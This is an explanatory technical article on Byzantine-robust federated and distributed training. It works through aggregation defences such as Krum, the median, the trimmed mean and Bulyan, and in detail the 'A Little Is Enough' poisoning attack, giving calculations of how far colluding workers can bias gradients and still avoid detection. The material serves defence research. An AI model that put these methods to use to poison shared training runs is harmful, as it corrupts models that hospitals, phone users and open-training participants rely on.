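# Attacks hidden in the natural spread of gradients, and defences that average over rounds

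## Training one model with participants who may be malicious

Distributed training uses many machines at once to fit one machine learning model. Each machine uses the data it holds to compute a proposed change to the model, and a central server combines the proposals. In federated learning, a widely used form, the data stay where they originated, such as on phones or in hospitals, and the machines send only their proposed changes. This arrangement spreads the computing work and can protect privacy, but it also gives every participant some control over the model. A participant with broken hardware or bad intentions can send a false proposal, and the server cannot check it by redoing the calculation because it never sees the data.

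One defence is to distrust any proposal that lies far from all the others. This stops crude sabotage but does much less against an attacker who sends a small, steady bias. Honest proposals also differ from one another within a single round, and those differences can conceal the bias. The proposed remedy is to average each participant's proposals over many rounds of training, so that the honest differences largely cancel and the bias remains.

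### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Calculating the gradient on all the data at every step would take too much compute, so machines estimate it on a small random sample called a batch. Taking many steps this way is called stochastic gradient descent.

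Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the distributed version that most later work follows. Training runs in synchronous rounds. In round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to $n$ workers, the machines that do the computing. Worker $i$ draws a batch and returns a gradient estimate $g_i$. The server puts the $n$ vectors through an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns them into one vector, and takes a step:

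$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, F(g_1, \dots, g_n).$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the step size. In ordinary training, $F$ is the plain average. If a worker sends nothing, the server uses a vector of zeros instead, so a missing message cannot stall the round.

Take a model with a single parameter, so that every gradient is one number, and ten workers. The true gradient is 1. Eight workers follow their instructions and, having drawn different batches, send

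$$4,\; -1,\; 2,\; 1,\; -2,\; 3,\; 2,\; -1.$$

Their mean is exactly 1 for simplicity; in a real round it would only be close to 1. Three of the eight have the wrong sign, which is normal with small batches. Suppose the ninth and tenth workers both send 1. The average of all ten is then 1, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ a parameter at 5 moves to 4.9.

If the tenth worker sends $-109$ instead, the ten numbers add up to $-100$, the average is $-10$, and the parameter moves from 5 to 6, which is ten times as far and in the wrong direction. The tenth worker can make the average equal any number $U$ by sending $10U - 9$.

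Blanchard and colleagues prove the general case in one line. Let the server form any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ with fixed non-zero weights. A single worker who knows the other vectors can force the result to be $U$ by sending

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i g_i\Big).$$

Adding honest workers to a plain average doesn't help, because the attacker can send a longer vector to compensate. Setting $\lambda_n$ to zero would help, but the server would have to know which worker to exclude. A non-linear rule such as the median can do better. The median of the ten numbers above is 1 whether the tenth worker sends 1 or $-109$.

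### The Byzantine worker

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything. The name comes from a fault model that Leslie Lamport and colleagues introduced to distributed computing in 1982. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing defences, includes hardware failures, software failures and corrupted local data under the term, as well as hostile intent. Every other worker is honest, which means it follows its instructions. The number of Byzantine workers is $f$, and their fraction is $\delta = f/n$. In the running example, the ninth and tenth workers are Byzantine, so $f = 2$ and $\delta = 0.2$.

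In Blanchard and colleagues' version of the usual threat model, these workers know the aggregation rule, see the honest vectors before choosing their own, and can act together. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) still lets attackers observe everyone else's updates. Few real attackers would be so well informed, but researchers assume they are because a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. Collusion matters too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a rule that withstands one Byzantine worker but fails against two working together.

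Islamov and colleagues require the attackers to be a minority ($\delta < 1/2$) and call the problem unsolvable otherwise. If half the workers computed gradients for a different loss but otherwise followed the protocol, the server would receive two equally consistent sets of vectors and have no reason to prefer either. The server may know an upper limit on $f$, but it does not know which workers are Byzantine.

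The malicious workers are also the same in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) states this assumption explicitly. The averaging defences rely on it, because a record of a worker's past is of little use if a different set of workers can be malicious in each round.

The server is trustworthy in this model. Blanchard and colleagues considered having it check the work by asking several workers to compute the same gradient and comparing their answers. They rejected this because every worker would need the same sample and would repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of sharing it out. In federated learning, the data are also private. The server therefore has to judge the workers by the vectors they send.

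As for what counts as success, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, give a definition that is typical of the field. A training algorithm is $(f, \epsilon)$-resilient if, despite up to $f$ Byzantine workers, it ends with parameters $\hat{x}$ at which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla Q(\hat{x})\|^2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $\nabla Q$ is the true gradient of the loss. In words, training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Nothing in the definition requires the server to identify an attacker. It also leaves aside backdoors, attacks that plant a hidden misbehaviour while overall accuracy stays high, and these form a largely separate problem.

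### Why honest workers disagree

How much honest workers' vectors differ from one another in a round is the honest spread, and it has two sources.

One is sampling noise. Let $f_i$ be the loss on all of worker $i$'s data. The worker computes its gradient on a random batch, so what it sends is $\nabla f_i(x)$ plus an error. The standard assumptions are that this error is zero on average, is independent from worker to worker, and has limited size:

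$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i - \nabla f_i(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2.$$

In the running example, all ten workers draw on the same pool of data, so each $\nabla f_i$ is 1. The squared distances of the eight honest workers' numbers from 1 average to 4, so $\sigma = 2$, twice the gradient the workers are trying to measure.

The squared distance is a sum over all coordinates, so in a large model it can be large even when the error in each coordinate is small. With a million parameters, a typical error of 0.002 in each one gives $\sigma = 2$. (Blanchard and colleagues use $\sigma$ for the error in one coordinate, so their $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, is the $\sigma^2$ used here.) Averaging over a batch divides $\sigma$ by the square root of the batch size, so reducing it from 2 to 1 in this example takes four times the computation.

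The other source is that workers hold different data. *SpectralKrum*, a proposal for a new defence, offers two everyday cases: *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that a phone reflects its owner's own habits with apps, and that a hospital's scans reflect the population of its region. The gradients then differ even if every worker uses all its data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, bound this part separately. With $f$ here standing for the average loss of the honest workers (the letter does double duty in the literature), they assume

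$$\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \le \zeta^2,$$

where $n_h$ is the number of honest workers. If all workers draw from one distribution, $\zeta = 0$.

To see the difference, change the example. Let four honest workers hold data on which the gradient is 2, and four hold data on which it is 0. The mean is still 1, but now $\zeta^2 = 1$. Because the sampling errors average to zero, the two parts simply add, and the expected squared distance of an honest vector from the true gradient is

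$$\sigma^2 + \zeta^2 = 4 + 1 = 5.$$

Larger batches reduce the spread in gradients caused by random sampling, but not the spread caused by differences between workers' data. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same point about workers whose data differ by class.

A worker's gradient and its error cannot be separated within one round. A worker who sends 3 may have a gradient of 2 and an error of 1, or a gradient of 0 and an error of 3. Averaging over many rounds separates them, because every new batch brings a new error while the worker's data stay the same. If the parameters barely move for a hundred rounds, the average of one worker's hundred vectors has a typical error of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$, so it settles near 2 or near 0, and not near 1.

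### Notation

A Byzantine worker who wants to avoid detection sends the honest mean shifted by a vector of length $z\sigma$, so $z$ measures the bias in units of the sampling noise. The crude attack of sending $-109$ has $z = 55$. With $z = 1$, the worker would send $-1$, as two honest workers did.

On the defending side, $K$ is the number of rounds over which a worker's vectors enter an average. The alternative to a fixed window is worker momentum, in which the worker sends a fading average of its own past gradients,

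$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t,$$

in place of the latest one. It averages over roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients, so $\beta = 0.9$ corresponds to about ten rounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of workers | 10 |
| $f$ | number of Byzantine workers | 2 |
| $\delta$ | Byzantine fraction, $f/n$ | 0.2 |
| $\sigma^2$ | sampling noise, summed over all coordinates | 4 |
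| $\zeta^2$ | data differences | 0 |
| $z$ | bias size, in units of $\sigma$ | 1 for a worker sending $-1$ |
| $K$ | window, in rounds | 1 (no averaging yet) |
| $\beta$ | weight that momentum keeps from the past | 0 (no averaging yet) |

### Where such training runs

Training of this kind was in daily use by 2025. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every production language model trained on user data in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning, with added protection against memorising any one user's text. Four American cancer centres are trying it on patient records. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes the usual loop, in which each centre trains the model behind its own firewall, and a central site merges the results and sends the new model back. The records cover more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, another member. The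 US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is building a separate network, and its *Federated Learning* lists four centres that it funds in 2026 to adapt a medical language model without moving patient data. Hospitals know one another and sign agreements, so a faulty worker is presumably more likely there than a hostile one.

Other models are trained in open runs over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a 72-billion-parameter language model and admitted anyone with the hardware. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 24.4 active in a round and 16.9 selected. Each trained for 30 steps on its own and then sent the total change, which takes the place of the gradient in the loop above. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributed machines, most of them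 with consumer graphics cards, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. This system fits the loop less well because it has no central server to average gradients and it splits the model by layers, so machines pass intermediate results to one another. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules for combining gradients do not protect those intermediate results, and proposes separate checks for them.

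Lidin and colleagues guard against bad submissions with a validator, a program that decides whose updates count. It tests whether a submission lowers the loss on a small amount of data and keeps a ranking of participants from round to round. The system also scales each update relative to the median length, so no participant can dominate by submitting a very large update.

Limiting the size of gradients protects against $-109$ but not against $-1$. If the two Byzantine workers in the running example both send $-1$, the average falls from 1 to 0.6, and the server receives four copies of $-1$, two of them from honest workers. In the next round, the honest workers will draw new batches and most will send something else, while the Byzantine workers can send $-1$ again. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that the label showing which worker sent a gradient is useful only when the server tracks the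 same worker over several rounds.

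## What single-round distance defences measure, and how much spread they can bear

The first defences against Byzantine workers were single-round rules, in which the server uses only the vectors it received in the current round. They all assume that honest vectors lie near one another, so a vector with many close neighbours is probably safe to follow. Their guarantees therefore weaken as the spread of the honest vectors grows.

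### Krum and Multi-Krum

One simple rule is to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show how two attackers can defeat it. In the running example, suppose the ninth worker sends $-10$ and the tenth sends $-98$. The mean of all ten numbers is then $-10$. Since the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks the ninth worker's number. The tenth worker's number is too far out to be picked, but it moves the mean to the number the ninth worker sent.

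The server could instead search for the tightest group of $n-f$ vectors, but the number of groups is prohibitive. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, there are about 159 billion. Blanchard and colleagues' compromise, Krum, gives each vector a score based only on its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ holds the $n-f-2$ vectors closest to $g_i$. The server adopts the vector with the lowest score and breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered worker. In the example each score covers six neighbours. The ninth worker's $-10$ scores 635, while the honest worker's 1 scores 23 and wins. The computation grows with $n^2$ times the number of parameters, which is affordable for a few dozen workers.

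Krum can select a Byzantine vector, but only one that lies fairly close to the honest ones. An honest vector has $f+1$ vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at most $f$ of those are Byzantine, so at least one honest vector is farther away than every neighbour. The distances between honest vectors therefore limit their scores, and a Byzantine vector has to match those scores to be selected. The farther apart the honest vectors are, the farther from them a selected Byzantine vector can be.

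Choosing one vector wastes the work of the other workers. In Multi-Krum the server averages the $m$ lowest-scoring vectors instead. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower version that runs Krum $m$ times, removing the selected vector each time. Later work usually defines Multi-Krum with scores computed only once, and they left open whether their guarantee holds for that version.

### Medians, trimmed means and Bulyan

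Other rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the $n$ values for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts those values as $a_1 \le \dots \le a_n$, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{a_{f+1} + a_{f+2} + \dots + a_{n-f}}{n-2f}.$$

If at most $f$ values are malicious, any that survive the trimming lie between honest values. The trimmed mean uses more of the honest values than the median does, but the server has to choose $f$ in advance.

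The geometric median works on whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors received,

$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \|v-g_i\|.$$

Squaring the distances would give the ordinary mean. Without the square, a very distant vector pulls no harder than a near one. The server approximates the geometric median by iteration, and Karimireddy and colleagues use three iterations in their experiments.

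A distance over a whole vector can hide a large error in one entry. In the earlier case of a million parameters, each with a typical error of 0.002, $\sigma = 2$. A Byzantine vector that equals the honest mean except for an error of 2 in one parameter is no farther from that mean than a typical honest vector, although that error is a thousand times the normal size. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) addresses this problem with Bulyan. The server first uses Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ vectors. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median.

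Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$ workers, so $f=2$ requires at least 11 and ten are too few. With $f=12$ it needs at least 51. With exactly 51, the server selects 27 vectors and averages only three values per parameter. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) uses a variant that selects 25 vectors and keeps one value per parameter.

The table shows the results of the other rules on the running example, where the true gradient is 1. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, taken here as the midpoint of the middle two of the ten values. Multi-Krum here averages $m = n-f-2 = 6$ vectors.

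| Rule | Ninth worker sends 1, tenth sends $-109$ | Both send $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $-10$ | 0.6 |
| Median, geometric median | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Krum | 1 | $-1$ |
| Multi-Krum | 1.33 | $-0.17$ |

Every robust rule withstands $-109$. When both Byzantine workers send $-1$, every robust rule does worse than the plain average, and Krum reverses the direction of the step. The vector Krum selects comes from the second worker, which is honest. The two Byzantine copies are close to that vector, so it ties for the best score and wins the tie. This is a single small draw, and other draws would give better results, but the noise here is twice the size of the gradient and the rules have little other information to use.

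### The condition behind Krum's guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the expected output of Krum lies within a certain distance of the true gradient $g$:

$$\|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Krum}] - g\|^2 \le 2\,\kappa(n,f)\,\sigma^2,$$

$$\kappa(n,f) = n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}.$$

If that distance is shorter than the gradient itself, the output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the gradient, and small steps reduce the loss. The guarantee therefore needs

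$$2\,\kappa(n,f)\,\sigma^2 < \|g\|^2.$$

Equivalently, the variance-to-norm ratio, $\sigma^2/\|g\|^2$, must be below $1/(2\kappa)$. For $n=51$ and $f=12$,

$$\kappa = 39 + \frac{12\cdot 37 + 144\cdot 38}{25} = 39 + \frac{5916}{25} \approx 276.$$

The squared length of the gradient must be more than about 551 times the sampling noise, so the gradient must be more than 23 times as long as $\sigma$. In the running example $\kappa = 18$, so the ratio must be below $1/36$, but it is 4. Batches would have to be more than 144 times as large to bring it below that limit.

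According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Bulyan has the same condition as Krum, and the coordinate-wise median needs only $(n-f)\,\sigma^2 < \|g\|^2$. The next table gives both requirements for the running example and for the four combinations of $n$ and $f$ in their experiments.

| Workers $n$ | Byzantine $f$ | Krum: $\lVert g\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ must exceed | Median: $\lVert g\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ must exceed |
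|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 36 | 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 127 | 20 |
| 25 | 11 | 3,438 | 14 |
| 51 | 12 | 551 | 39 |
| 51 | 24 | 31,206 | 27 |

The median's condition becomes easier to meet as attackers replace honest workers, so it can't reflect the real danger. These conditions are assumptions of the proofs. A rule may still do well when its condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked how often real training meets the condition. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 51 workers and 83 images per gradient. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 25 workers and 50 images per gradient. In 400 of their 440 runs, they attacked training defended by Krum, the median or Bulyan. Krum's condition held at no step in 394 of these runs. In the other six, neither Krum's condition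 nor the median's held for more than four of the 3,000 steps. The noise was often at least ten times too large for all three rules.

The attacks in those runs came from two earlier papers that had reported defeating the same rules. El-Mhamdi and colleagues used nearly the same models, batch sizes and worker numbers as those papers, and infer that the condition probably failed in the earlier experiments too. If so, the attacks do not contradict the theorems, which do not cover gradients that noisy. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) extend the experiments to 3,680 runs and six defences in the final version of the study, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In the abstract, they call the need for low variance the main weakness of the defences of the time.

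### Why the ratio worsens late in training

Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient approaches zero because the gradients of individual examples cancel out. Those individual gradients may still be large, so a random batch gives a noisy estimate. In the running example, $\sigma$ is 2 and Krum's guarantee holds while the gradient is longer than $\sqrt{36}\cdot 2 = 12$. A gradient of length 100 easily meets this condition, but a gradient of length 1 falls far short of it with the same $\sigma$.

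Blanchard and colleagues recognised this limit in 2017. Where the squared gradient is below $2\kappa\sigma^2$, they write, Byzantine workers may use the noise to bias the server's choice. Their convergence result should therefore be read as a guarantee that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat". The noise determines how flat this region is, and in the example the gradient there can be as large as 12. A model that can fit every training example is a partial exception, because the individual gradients then shrink too, which reduces the noise.

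In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a collapse of this kind, which they call late-stage failure. They tested Multi-Krum with 20% of workers maliciously training on flipped labels, such as cats labelled as dogs. The defence held for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack's success rate averaged 41.97%.

Che and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that all updates shrink as the model converges, so the distances between honest and malicious updates also shrink, until the server can no longer tell them apart. This does not follow, because shrinking all updates equally does not change their relative distances. If every vector shrinks to a hundredth of its length, every squared distance shrinks to a ten-thousandth, the order of the scores stays the same, and Krum picks the same worker. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median shrink in proportion.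 Another of Che and colleagues' assumptions supports the argument better: honest updates late in training are random with a mean of zero. The honest updates then have no common direction, and the variance-to-norm ratio is infinite. The observed collapse is consistent with this explanation, although the experiment does not separate a worsening ratio from other possible causes.

### Failure with no attacker present

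These rules can fail even when every worker is honest, because honest gradients vary. Karimireddy and colleagues gave a simple example in 2021. An odd number of honest workers each send $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. Krum returns one of the vectors it received, and the median of an odd number of such values is also $+1$ or $-1$, so both always have an error of 1. The plain average has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{51} \approx 0.14$ with 51 workers, and less with more workers.

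Karimireddy and colleagues include Bulyan in this result, but it holds for Bulyan only if the server sets $f$ fairly high. With $n=51$ and $f=12$, Bulyan averages three values near the median, which are all equal, but with $f=1$ it averages 47, which normally include both signs. The trimmed mean does well here. If 26 workers send $+1$ and 25 send $-1$, trimming 12 from each end leaves 14 values of $+1$ and 13 of $-1$, which average to $1/27$.

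The noise in that example is symmetric, so the errors cancel over many rounds, but skewed noise produces a lasting bias. Karimireddy and colleagues give a distribution with density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its mean is 1.5 and its median about 1.26, so a server that takes medians underestimates the mean by about 16%, however many workers it has.

The same thing happens with real data. Karimireddy and colleagues made an imbalanced version of MNIST in which each class has half as many images as the one before. They shuffled the images and divided them equally among 16 honest workers, who computed each gradient on a single image. In a typical round, about eight workers draw the largest class, four draw the second largest, and the remaining four draw from the other eight. Gradients from the same class lie close together, so the median, the geometric median and Krum all follow the two largest classes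 and treat the rest as outliers. Accuracy with these rules stopped at 75%, the share of the two largest classes in the data, and the model learned nothing about the other eight digits.

The trimmed mean did not hit this ceiling. Its success depends on how much the server trims, since with $f=0$ it is the plain average. A batch of one image is also extreme. Karimireddy and colleagues think median-like rules may be adequate for standard image tasks with large batches, where the noise is close to a bell curve. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where rare but large gradients carry information the model needs.

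### Sharper bounds on the same rules

The factor of 551 comes from a 2017 proof, and later work shows that much of it was slack. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its worst-case squared error relative to the honest spread. With $R$ for their robustness coefficient,

$$R = \sup \frac{\|\hat{g} - \bar{g}\|^2}{V}.$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the rule's output, $\bar{g}$ is the mean of the $n-f$ honest vectors, and $V$ is the average squared distance of those vectors from $\bar{g}$. The supremum is the worst case over all possible vectors and all choices of which workers are honest. A coefficient of 4 means that attackers can push $\hat{g}$ away from $\bar{g}$ by up to twice the typical distance of an honest vector from $\bar{g}$.

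For $n=51$ and $f=12$, their formulas give the limits below. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the upper limit for the trimmed mean as $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$.

| Rule | $R$ is at least | $R$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.79 | 8.42 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=39$ | 1.78 | 5.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 3.85 |

The 0.44 is $f/(n-2f)$, a lower bound that applies to every aggregation rule. Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and Multi-Krum's smaller upper bound supports this preference, but the two ranges overlap so much that Multi-Krum has not yet been proven better. The table also doesn't show that the trimmed mean beats both. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians as an open problem.

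A small example gives Multi-Krum's lower limit. Suppose 12 workers send $-1$, 27 send 0 and 12 send a number just below 1. The last group is slightly closer to the zeros than the first, so the server keeps it, discards the $-1$s and gets an average of about 0.31. But the server cannot tell from one round's numbers which of the two outer groups is honest. If the workers who sent $-1$ are honest and those near $+1$ are Byzantine, the honest mean is about $-0.31$ and the squared error is 1.78 times the honest spread.

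In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a robustness bound for a slightly adapted version of Multi-Krum, which scores each vector on its $n-f-1$ nearest neighbours. Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but their definition uses the same number of neighbours. Their main contributions are therefore the tighter measure and the upper and lower bounds.

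The number of parameters matters less than some bounds suggest. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives the coordinate-wise median an error bound that grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. Its bound for the geometric median does not grow with model size. The square-root factor comes from measuring spread by unsquared distances. Squared distances add up across coordinates, so a bound on the squared error for one parameter carries over to the whole vector, and the trimmed mean's 3.85 holds for a model of any size.

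The new coefficients also relax the condition on noise. By the same geometric argument as before, Krum's average output points the right way if the squared gradient exceeds 8.42 times the noise, instead of 551 times. For Multi-Krum the factor is 5.35. The old factor grows with the number of workers. With 510 workers and 120 attackers, which is the same Byzantine fraction, it rises to about 43,000, while the new factor for Krum stays at 8.42.

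Even so, the noise that El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured is often too high. It was often at least ten times even the median's limit, which is $1/39$ of the squared gradient at $n=51$ and $f=12$. In those cases the noise was more than a quarter of the squared gradient, and Multi-Krum's new bound allows less than a fifth. In the running example the noise is four times the squared gradient, and Krum's new limit for ten workers with two attackers is about an eighth of the squared gradient.

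## How an attack stays inside the honest spread

When the two Byzantine workers in the ten-worker example both sent $-1$, their values were no farther from the true gradient than a typical honest worker's, and every robust rule did worse than the plain average. Attackers can do the same in a model with a million parameters by slightly shifting the value they send for each one. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the method that most later attacks build on.

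### Shifting every parameter a little

Each attacker first computes an ordinary gradient on its own data. The attackers pool these gradients and calculate, for each parameter $j$, the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$. They then all send the same vector, whose entries are

$$v_j = \mu_j + z\,s_j.$$

A minus sign works equally well. The squares of the $s_j$ add up to $\sigma^2$, so the whole vector lies at distance $z\sigma$ from the honest mean, while an honest vector lies at about $\sigma$. No single entry is unusual either, which helps the attack against Bulyan's second stage.

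The attackers do not need to see anyone else's gradients, although the usual threat model allows it. If twelve attackers estimate the mean from their own twelve gradients, their error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29\sigma$, which weakens the attack very little.

### Where the limit on the shift comes from

Baruch and colleagues choose $z$ so that the attackers' value becomes the median of all the values the server receives. Take their example of 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values lie even farther out than theirs. In general they need

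$$h = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$$

such workers. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a table gives the share $\Phi(z)$ of them that fall below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The 2019 preprint takes the largest $z$ for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-h}{n}.$$

With $h=2$ the right-hand side is $48/50 = 0.96$, and $z$ is 1.75.

This calculation treats all 50 values as random draws, but 24 of them come from the attackers. The two outlying values must come from the 26 honest workers, so the fraction should be $24/26 \approx 0.92$, which lowers $z$ to about 1.43. The formula seems to have changed by the time the paper reached NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer writes the fraction as $(n-f-h)/(n-f)$, which counts only honest workers. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*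 (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent formula.

The limit depends heavily on the number of attackers. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the attackers need 14 honest workers whose values lie beyond theirs. The preprint's formula then gives $z = 0.60$ and the corrected one gives 0.36. Baruch and colleagues used these worker counts in their main experiments but applied shifts of up to 1.5. They justify this by the 1.75 from the example with 24 attackers, but their own formula does not support shifts that large with 12.

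The attack worked anyway because the formula gives only the largest shift at which the attackers' value is the median, not the largest shift the server would fail to notice. If the attackers go farther, the median remains at an honest value about 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, but other rules may still accept the attackers' vectors. For Krum, the limit depends on the distances between vectors.

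### One round of Krum

Take $n=51$ workers, $f=12$ of them Byzantine, and let all of them draw on the same data. The 39 honest vectors are the true gradient plus independent errors with expected squared length $\sigma^2$. The attackers all send the honest mean shifted by $z\sigma$. In a model with many parameters, the squared distances between vectors come out close to their expected values:

- between two honest vectors, $2\sigma^2$, because each contributes its own error;
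- between an attacker's vector and an honest one, $(1+z^2)\,\sigma^2$, because only the honest vector has a random error;
- between two attackers' vectors, 0.

Krum adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2 = 37$ nearest neighbours. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the 11 other attackers, at no distance at all, followed by 26 honest workers. Its score is

$$26\,(1+z^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

For $z \ge 1$, an honest worker's nearest neighbours are 37 of the other 38 honest workers, so its score is $37 \cdot 2\sigma^2 = 74\sigma^2$. For $z < 1$, the attackers are nearer to it than the other honest workers are, so its score is $(62+12z^2)\,\sigma^2$.

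| Bias size $z$ | Attacker's score, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Honest worker's score, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 65 | attacker |
| 1 | 52 | 74 | attacker |
| 1.3 | 69.9 | 74 | attacker |
| 1.5 | 84.5 | 74 | honest worker |

The scores are equal when $1+z^2 = 74/26$, or $z \approx 1.36$. Below that value the server adopts the attackers' vector outright.

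The attackers' vector contains a bias but no random error, so for $z<1$ it is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. Even a single attacker would have this advantage. Sending identical copies fills 11 places in each attacker's sum with zeros, which raises the limit on $z$ from 1 to 1.36. More copies raise it further. With 24 attackers among the 51 workers, only two honest vectors enter an attacker's score, and the limit is 4.9. Estimating the mean from 12 gradients adds about $\sigma^2/12$ to the attackers' squared distance to each honest vector, which lowers the limit only from 1.36 to 1.33.

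Real gradients depart from this model. Baruch and colleagues attacked MNIST training with 12 of 51 workers and $z=1.5$. The model predicts that Krum will choose an honest worker in this setting, but Krum did worst of all the rules they tested, probably in part because errors in different parameters are not independent. If these errors tend to rise and fall together, some honest workers will err in the attackers' direction and lie closer to them than the average distance used here. An attacker's score counts only the nearest 26 of the 39 honest workers, so these closer workers lower its score and make Krum more likely to choose it.

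### Why filtering did worse than averaging

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much damage a given shift does when no unshifted gradients dilute it. They had every worker shift every parameter by the same number of standard deviations and recorded the best accuracy that training reached.

| Shift $z$ by all workers | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
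| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They then attacked CIFAR-10 training with 20% of the workers and a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative falls, since accuracy was only 59.6% to begin with, so the final accuracies were about 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. Krum's final accuracy is close to the 20.9% reached when every worker shifted its parameters, which suggests that Krum selected an attacker in nearly every round. Even with 5% of the workers Byzantine, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

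Plain averaging performed best because it dilutes the bias. In the example with 12 attackers among 51 workers, the average moves by $12z/51$ standard deviations, or $0.24\sigma$ when $z=1$. The robust rules dilute the bias less because they discard honest vectors. The table gives the bias under each rule in this example, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Bias in the result at $z=1$, in units of $\sigma$ |
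|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.24 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=39$ | 0.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.39 |
| Krum | 1 |

Multi-Krum ranks all 12 attackers ahead of every honest worker, so the server keeps their vectors and discards 12 honest ones. With the trimmed mean, the server drops the 12 highest and 12 lowest values for each parameter. About six honest values typically lie above the attackers' value, so trimming the highest values removes those six and about six of the attackers' copies, leaving the other six. Trimming the lowest values removes 12 honest ones that would have helped offset them. Baruch and colleagues tested a variant that averages the $n-2f$ values closest to the median, and its bias is even larger, at roughly 0.6.

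Bulyan combines both faults. If all 12 attackers pass its first stage, their vectors make up 12 of the 27 that remain. Their value is then the median for about 70% of the parameters, and the server averages three copies of it for each of these.

An honest vector chosen by Krum would also lie about $\sigma$ from the mean, but its error would point in a new direction each round, while the attackers' error always points the same way.

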